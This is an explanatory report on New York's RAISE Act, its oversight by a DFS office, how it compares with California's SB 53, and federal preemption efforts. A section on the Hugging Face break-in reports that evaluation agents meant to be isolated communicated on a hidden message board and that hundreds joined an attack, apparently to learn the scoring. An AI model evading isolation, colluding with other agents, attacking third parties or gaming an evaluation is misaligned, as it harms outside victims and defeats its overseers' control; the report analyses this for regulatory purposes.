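# New York's Department of Financial Services as a frontier AI regulator, California's SB 53 and federal preemption

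## What New York and California require of frontier AI developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, governs the safety of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks, insurers and virtual-currency firms, will oversee the companies that build those models. California's counterpart, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has been in force for almost a year. Both laws require developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report certain serious incidents to the state. Neither requires developers to get a state agency's approval before releasing a model.

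Federal officials object to state laws of this kind. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge and discourage them. In September 2026, a White House official wrote in an email, "The most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

The best argument for having a financial regulator oversee AI developers is probably that DFS has already built a supervisory staff for another new technical industry, virtual currency. In testimony to the New York State Assembly, an official who had run DFS's Research and Innovation Division for four years described tripling the virtual-currency team's headcount, issuing 11 pieces of guidance and collecting more than $200 million in enforcement actions. DFS also has experience with fast incident reporting,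 since its cybersecurity regulation already gives banks and insurers 72 hours to report an incident, the same period that the RAISE Act sets. But none of this involves judging whether an AI model is dangerous, and DFS licenses virtual-currency companies, which gives it more control over them than it will have over AI developers. The law firm Alston & Bird described the Act as a significant expansion of the department's authority.

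### A developer's duties under the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the December text, so descriptions of the Act from before spring 2026 are often wrong about its deadlines and penalties. The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), has ten sections, numbered 1420 to 1429.

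The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model (trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, counting its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the Act's duties apply only to large frontier developers. The Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, and also Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

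A large frontier developer must first file a disclosure statement with an office inside DFS. The Act does not name the office, but JD Supra's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* reported that Hochul announced it in January 2026 as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), with a wider brief over the state's AI and digital technology laws. The statement gives the developer's business names, principal address, New York offices, three ranked contacts and owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns, or has owned in the past five years, five percent or more of it. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer must list only owners of fifty percent or more, which in practice may mean the parent company alone. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or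 the information materially changes.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The Act sets no safety standard that a developer must meet to register, and it gives DIGIT no express power to refuse, suspend or revoke a registration, so the requirement only partly resembles a licensing rule.

Registered developers also pay the full cost of administering the Act, which DFS divides among them in pro-rata shares. The statute does not specify whether the shares are based on revenue, number of models or some other measure. Because so few companies are above the revenue threshold, the choice of measure could greatly affect what each one pays.

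The main substantive duty is the frontier AI framework, a public document on how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Act defines that risk narrowly: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things:

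- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The developer must set out in its framework its capability thresholds, the safeguards that apply when a model crosses one, and how it uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), and handles risks from models it uses only internally. It must review the framework yearly and publish any material change within thirty days, with a justification. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself, and the state can then penalize it for not following them. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the same design in California's law,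 under which companies, which hold most of the expertise, devise the practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. New York's Act contains no express power to inspect a developer or test a model, so it is less clear how much the state can check.

A developer must publish a transparency report when or before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Small frontier developers need to include only a website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. The system cards that leading companies already publish with their models satisfy the requirement if they contain this information. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information,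 but it must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years.

A model used only inside the company doesn't require a transparency report. For those models, the state depends on a large developer to send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule. The word "any" weakens this requirement because the clause doesn't oblige the developer to carry out an assessment in a given quarter, although its framework must describe how it assesses such risks.

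The last requirement, incident reporting, applies to every frontier developer, large or small. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### Who enforces the Act, and how ready they are

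DIGIT's own fines are small. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that the developer fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it, plus any assessment owed. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

The state attorney general can seek heavier penalties in a civil action, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. These actions apply only to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with their framework, fail to report an incident, or violate their own framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the Act specifies no penalty if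 they don't. Private parties cannot sue under the Act.

DIGIT's leverage comes mainly from its power to write rules, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called broad in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office may adopt regulations to implement the Act, and it "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as follow-up information after an incident. Read together with the general rulemaking power, this wording probably lets DIGIT impose such requirements, though a developer's lawyers could argue that permission to consider a requirement is not permission to impose it.

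DIGIT can also share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Shared reports stay exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan 2026) proposed using an existing financial-regulatory platform as a secure channel to other states, which is one practical advantage of housing the office in DFS. From January 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report with anonymized incident data and any changes to the Act it recommends.

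Hochul named the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Spangler reported that Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. The registration portal opened on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, to be led by Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division. The unit was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

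Some technical help may come from a research center that Hochul set up in November. Its staff will examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or could produce dangerous results (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026).

### How New York's law compares with SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) called it the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation. New York's amendment copied much of SB 53, including the language on transparency reports (Pozza, Scott and White, *The RAISE Act*, 2026), the framework duty and the revenue threshold (Davis Polk, 2026).

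| | New York (RAISE Act) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Critical safety incident | Four kinds of event | Same |
| Receiving agency | DIGIT, inside DFS | Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 15 days from discovery |
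| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Same |
| Registration | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | None |
| Fees | Pro-rata share of the cost of oversight | None |
| Rulemaking | General power to implement the Act, with scope for further reporting duties | No comparable general power |
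| Whistleblower protection | None in the Act | Protection for staff who work on catastrophic risk; large developers must run an anonymous internal channel |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; $1,000 a day for registration failures | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Can a federal standard count as compliance? | Yes, for incident reports, if DIGIT designates it | Yes, for incident reports, if the Office of Emergency Services designates it |

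Developers can use most of the same paperwork in both states. A developer can publish a single framework and a single transparency report per model, and send the same quarterly summary to each state. It can also write one incident report, provided that it meets New York's 72-hour deadline. In practice, that will also satisfy California's 15-day deadline, which Alston & Bird described as markedly more lenient. New York adds the disclosure statement with its ownership list, the assessment, a higher penalty for repeat violations and an agency that can write new rules.

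California's law protects employees better than New York's. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, which leaves New York staff with the state's general labor law and a portal that the attorney general's office runs for tech workers who know of dangerous or illegal AI development. This gap matters because the regime relies heavily on companies' own accounts of themselves, and employees are often the only people outside management who can tell when those accounts are false.

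Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) identifies clauses on federal standards in both states' laws and in a newer Illinois law. In New York, DIGIT may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead if it declares its intent to do so. It must send DIGIT copies of its reports as it files them, and failing to meet the federal standard violates the New York Act. New York's clause covers only incident reports, so the requirements for registration, the framework and the transparency report would remain however strict the federal rules were.

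The two states' requirements may not stay aligned. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, Newsom proposed emergency state authority to shut down AI, baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems). Hochul has said that New York could look at a "kill switch" as well. If California enacts even part of Newsom's proposal, its law will go well beyond disclosure and be stricter than New York's.

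### Would the Hugging Face break-in have been reportable?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an August 2026 investigation, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, but the episode is close to what most people would picture as a loss of control, so it is a good test of New York's definition. The test assumes that the model was above the computing threshold and had enough of a connection to New York for the Act to apply, which is uncertain for a model that a company runs only internally and in another state.

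Theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Loss of control of a frontier model has the same requirement. Nobody was reported hurt, so neither definition is met, whatever the agents reached on Hugging Face's systems.

The definition also includes harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk." The break-in fits the conduct this covers almost exactly, since it was a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight by agents outside their developer's control. But the Act's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no reported harm from the break-in comes near that.

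The remaining kind of incident, the only one that requires no injury or damage, is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A hidden message board between agents that were supposed to be isolated looks like subversion of controls, but whether it was deceptive is more debatable. The behavior must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

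OpenAI could point out that the agents were in an evaluation that invited them to hack. But "this behavior" is better read as deceiving the developer, which a test of hacking skill is not designed to bring out, so the exception would not apply. It is less clear whether the last condition, increased risk, is met. Several hundred agents coordinating an attack on another company seems like strong evidence that it is, but their motive was only to find out the scoring rules, which points somewhat the other way.

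The break-in was probably reportable on one of the four grounds, but a developer that preferred not to report it would have had a reasonable argument. The developer also makes the first judgment about whether an incident has occurred, because the 72-hour deadline runs from when it determines or reasonably believes that one has. The Act partly addresses this by letting members of the public report incidents too. Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, although DIGIT would not have had to review it. SB 53 defines an incident in the same words, so the break-in would probably have been reportable in California too, within 15 days.

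### The computing threshold and the models below it

All these duties depend on the definition of a frontier model, which may already be out of date. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability.

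"Most" leaves open the possibility that some of Anthropic's models are above the threshold. If even one is, Anthropic is a frontier developer and would still have to register, pay its share and publish a framework. The other duties apply to individual models, so New York would not require a transparency report, quarterly summary or incident report for a Claude model below the threshold, whatever the model could do. A developer whose models were all below the threshold would have none of these duties and would not need to register.

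Kaplan's figures may or may not count computing power the way the Act does. The Act counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A model whose latest round of training used little computing power could therefore cross the threshold once the developer adds the earlier rounds. DIGIT could usefully settle the method by rule, but it probably could not lower the threshold that way, because the number is in the statute. It would recommend statutory changes to the legislature in its annual report, which is not due until January 2028.

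California's definition uses the same threshold and has the same problem. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature did warn that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier," may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. But the models Kaplan describes are from one of the largest developers, and some of them were ahead of everyone else's.

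## Federal attempts to override state AI laws and the case for them

Many Republicans in Washington think states should not write definitions like this one at all. President Trump made this case in Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Republican members of Congress have made much the same case in letters and bills.

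### The arguments for a single national rule

Trump's first complaint in the order was that state laws create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, Republican sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI, also want uniform standards to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. S&P Global cited a count of 145 AI-related state laws enacted in 2025, over 50% more than in the previous year.

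Very few of those laws deal with the catastrophic risks of frontier models, though, and a developer can reuse most of its New York paperwork in California. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo on state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025, presents these laws as a starting point for Congress that reflects what Americans want. The patchwork argument is more convincing as a forecast, because DIGIT can write new rules and Governor Newsom wants the power to shut AI down. In a few years, developers could face state duties that actually conflict.

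These laws seem to impose little cost on smaller firms. A start-up that hasn't trained a model above the computing threshold has no duties under New York's law, and the heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act could be harder on some young companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with revenue of just over $50 million would count as large if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over three years. A well-funded lab could meet that test long before it reached New York's revenue threshold.

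David Sacks, who was Trump's special adviser on AI when the president signed the order, has a related worry about rules that suit big companies. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation for frontier labs, and Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). But this objection applies to heavy regulation by any government, so it doesn't help much in choosing between federal and New York regulation.

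A more serious argument is that one large state can end up setting policy for everyone. According to S&P Global, Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, both Republicans, wrote to the Commerce Department that the RAISE Act's broad reach makes New York a "de facto national regulator." A frontier model is usually one product sold across the country, and voters in Texas have no say in who runs DIGIT. The main reply is that New York mostly requires developers to publish and report information, which doesn't change the product Texans get. That reply wouldn't apply to a state with the power to order a model shut down. The argument is also in some tension with the one about a patchwork, because if every company follows the strictest state, there is in practice one set of rules.

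Supporters of overriding state laws also cite competition with China. In the letter published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, the members warned of "ceding future economic growth and global AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party." Trump likewise described a race with adversaries for supremacy. But writing a framework and filing reports costs very little compared with training a frontier model. An order to stop could slow a lab down, but neither New York nor California can issue one under its current frontier law. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce.

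Trump's order mostly leaves out what may be a better argument, that the federal government is better equipped to regulate frontier AI. Its intelligence agencies and national laboratories can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, while DIGIT hired its first full-time employee in September. This is a good reason to have a federal law, but it isn't obviously a reason to forbid states from having their own, and most of the fight in Congress has been about whether to block state laws.

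### Executive Order 14365 and what came of it

Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025. The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation inside a larger legislative package. Senators revised it to tie enforcement to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.5 billion federal fund for internet connections. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that the revised text was still a blanket ban and probably put the whole fund at risk, not just the $500 million the package added. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored a five-year compromise but then opposed it, saying it could let large technology companies keep exploiting children and creators. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. House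 Republican leaders later tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up in early December.

Trump signed the executive order on December 11. A president can't repeal a state law this way, so the order directs federal agencies to use the powers and money they already have. By June 2026 only the Justice Department had met its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group.

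| Instrument | Deadline | Record by early December 2026 | Does it target disclosure and reporting laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force (Justice Department) | January 10, 2026 | In place since January 9 | It can, but need not |
| List of "onerous" state laws (Commerce Department) | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished in June; no confirmed publication since | Yes |
| Notice on broadband money (Commerce Department) | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished in June; no confirmed publication since | Through the list |
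| Federal disclosure standard (Federal Communications Commission) | 90 days after the list | No confirmed start | Yes |
| Policy statement (Federal Trade Commission) | March 11, 2026 | Proposal on July 1; no confirmed final version | No |
| Legislative recommendation (White House) | None | Out on March 20 | It gives them no exemption |

The task force's sole job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The Justice Department has since gone to court over Colorado's AI law, but not over New York's or California's.

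Other parts of the order depend on the Commerce list. Commerce must identify at least the laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and those that may compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the Constitution. The RAISE Act and SB 53 are mainly disclosure and reporting laws, so they are obvious candidates for the second group if an official thinks mandatory safety reports are unconstitutional compelled speech. Some websites say the list came out on March 11, but the Washington Legal Foundation still described it as unpublished three months later, and it is unconfirmed whether Commerce has released it since.

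Without a list, the threat to broadband money has little force. The notice was supposed to make states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds (money for purposes other than building networks), as far as federal law allows. The order also directs every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants, and agencies have no deadline and don't need to wait for Commerce. A state that already had an offending law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law during the grant period, so New York would not have to repeal the RAISE Act.

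The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications networks, has the task that bears most directly on New York's and California's laws. It must open a proceeding on whether to set a national standard for what AI developers disclose and report, which would override any conflicting state law. The FCC's power to do that is disputed. It has 90 days to open the proceeding, starting when Commerce publishes the list, so Commerce's delay has also postponed the FCC's deadline.

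The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, did act, but almost four months late. On July 1 it proposed a policy statement under which it would pursue companies that distort a model's outputs toward undisclosed objectives, such as an ideological agenda (Arnold & Porter, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that this could include companies that steer outputs to comply with a state law. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI Act as a law that appears to coerce companies into altering outputs. It also cited the proposal's view that federal regulation implicitly overrides such a state law wherever the two conflict. Both sitting commissioners voted to seek comments, which were due by July 31.

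Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 requires a model to give different answers, so the FTC's theory hardly applies to them. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) asked the commission to withdraw the statement anyway. It argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that its vague wording encourages officials to improperly pressure developers. Trump had also cited the First Amendment in objecting to state reporting laws.

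The last instrument was a recommendation to Congress for a federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The order barred its drafters from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions did not include laws on catastrophic risk, though the drafters could add others. On March 20, 2026, the White House published the framework, which has no legal force of its own. In it, the White House asked Congress to override unduly burdensome state laws and to keep states from regulating AI development.

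### The FRONTIER Act, from a three-year ban to a federal minimum

Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had helped persuade her. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have preempted state laws for three years. The preemption covered any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model," as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, but not laws about what happens after a model is deployed. *Unpacking the Great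 American AI Act*, by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that this could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Over the next seven weeks the sponsors reworked the draft and narrowed its preemption, according to a statement from Trahan on Capitol Releases. Obernolte introduced the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925 on July 23. Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules on how people use and deploy AI, their protections for minors, and control over their own purchases.

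This covered fewer subjects than the June draft, but Section 9 has no end date, while the draft had a three-year limit. The narrower scope did little for New York, because the three areas are almost exactly what the RAISE Act regulates. The sponsors evidently meant the clause to override existing laws too, although the word "new" might suggest otherwise, since the summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws it is for. New York could perhaps have argued that its ownership disclosures should stay because they have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but DIGIT would then have kept a register of companies it no longer oversaw.

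In exchange, developers would have faced tougher federal rules than either state has. Large developers would need an annual independent audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a federally licensed verification organization to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

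Under the bill, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers directly for up to $1 million per violation per day. New York's attorney general might therefore have gained stronger enforcement powers while DFS lost nearly all of its role.

The federal definition of a reportable incident also looks better in one respect. The bill's summary counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident without mentioning death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would have been much easier to classify. But the bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the states, and the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise it but not lower it. If more efficient training keeps bringing powerful models below the threshold, the regulator couldn't extend the rules to cover them, and states might not be allowed to cover them with their own reporting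 laws.

The bill stalled. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working that month on a separate draft that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

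In November Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act and switched it to floor preemption, under which federal law would set a minimum and displace weaker state rules but leave stronger ones in force. New York could keep any requirement that went further than the federal one, and add others. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards, which makes it more important that states can set their own.

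Transformer compared it with two other proposals that also would not override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Republicans used to require preemption in exchange for supporting a federal bill, but these drafts do not include full preemption.

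### The White House accord and the new Congress

While Congress argued, the administration asked companies for voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

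The accord goes further on auditing than the RAISE Act, which only requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. But the accord is not a statute, so it displaces no state law, and a company that signed it must still register with DIGIT if New York's law applies to it. The accord may have more effect as an argument against state regulation, since opponents can now say that the largest developers are already under a kind of federal supervision.

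The November midterms made a broad override of state laws much less likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January. Transformer (November 2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Trump could therefore hold out for more preemption than the current drafts contain, and Democrats who badly want a federal regulator might agree to some. Lawmakers would have to introduce new bills, because any that the present Congress hasn't passed expire on January 3, 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect.

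## The case for state rules and the industry campaigns for and against them

Until Congress passes a law, state laws are the only binding American rules written for frontier AI. Governor Hochul has based much of her case for New York's law on the lack of federal rules. In September 2026 she called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions," Spangler reported.

### What states can offer while Congress waits

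Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, has argued that waiting to regulate AI could be dangerous. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he imagined a company that spends six months on safety testing while a rival spends three and launches first. The careful company loses market share, cuts testing to three months for its next model, and then keeps cutting. A law that binds both companies could stop this, and Bores argued that minimum standards and transparency rules had already done so for cybersecurity in New York.

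The final Act sets no minimum for testing, so the hasty company could promise three months of testing in its framework, keep that promise and comply in full. The state can punish a company that promises six months and delivers three, which is useful but doesn't end the race that Bores described.

States can also revise their rules sooner than Congress can. By November 2026, before the RAISE Act had taken effect, New York had a proposal for a second version. It would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to scrutinize model development and potentially limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The California Attorney General (2025) warned in a letter to congressional leaders that preemption would deny Americans the benefits of this kind of experimentation.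 But states are fast only relative to Congress, since eighteen months will have passed between the New York legislature's vote and the day the Act takes effect.

Supporters of state rules can answer the complaint about conflicting duties by pointing to how closely the existing laws match. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026) that developers did not yet face the substantial extra burden that advocates of preemption had predicted.

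This argument works well for the laws of 2026, but it fits badly with the previous one, because states probably can't experiment quickly and keep a common rulebook for long. If New York uses its freedom to revise its law and adopts licensed audits or computing limits, the law will no longer match California's. Illinois has already added independent audits.

The argument from secrecy is harder to answer. Narayan pointed out that AI companies often use stronger models in-house than they sell, sometimes with weaker safeguards. Most of the agents in July's Hugging Face break-in were instances of an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the company had turned off safeguards that would normally block high-risk hacking. The public cannot test a model like that, but the confidential summaries that developers must send DIGIT will at least give state officials a regular view of such systems.

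Narayan proposed that DFS share these reports with other states through an existing secure platform for financial regulation. Officials in a state with no frontier law could then learn of a danger to their residents, and New York wouldn't need new legislation, since the Act already lets DIGIT share reports with other government bodies. But the plan would give many more people access to sensitive documents. Other states' public-records laws may not protect the reports as New York's does, so DFS would probably want a confidentiality agreement with each state first.

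It's less clear that anyone will do much with the reports. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted that neither New York's law nor California's gives officials a framework for analyzing them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York has much the same weakness. Outside experts can't analyze the incident reports instead, because the public will not see them, as Bot Mutiny complained in *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

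### How the New York bill changed between June 2025 and March 2026

The bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025 was much stricter than the current Act. It would have barred developers from releasing models they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." The table draws mainly on Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

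| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Smaller models distilled from frontier models | Covered if the distillation cost at least $5 million | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | Dropped |
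| Deaths or serious injuries that define the worst harms | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Kept, in California's form |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | Kept |
| What counts as an incident | Includes events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already caused harm |
| Report of imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | Added: 24 hours |
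| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| DFS office, registration and fees | None | Added |

Lawmakers probably removed two other protections, annual third-party audits and a whistleblower section, before the June vote. MultiState reported both removals and said that Bores's office believed New York labor law covered most of the same conduct. Davis Wright Tremaine still listed an audit among the bill's requirements in December, so accounts differ on whether the June text required one.

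In the New York State Senate press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes and Bores wrote that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill their bill or water it down. They did not name any firms or break down the spending. Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the industry lobbied.

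Opponents usually argued that such laws stifle innovation and that the federal government should set AI rules. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had earlier fought SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed, according to AI News.

Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the New York bill if she could not replace all of its text with California's, and Bores then negotiated a compromise. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that the governor did not publicly explain the shift. But Davis Wright Tremaine quoted a signing memorandum in which Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity."

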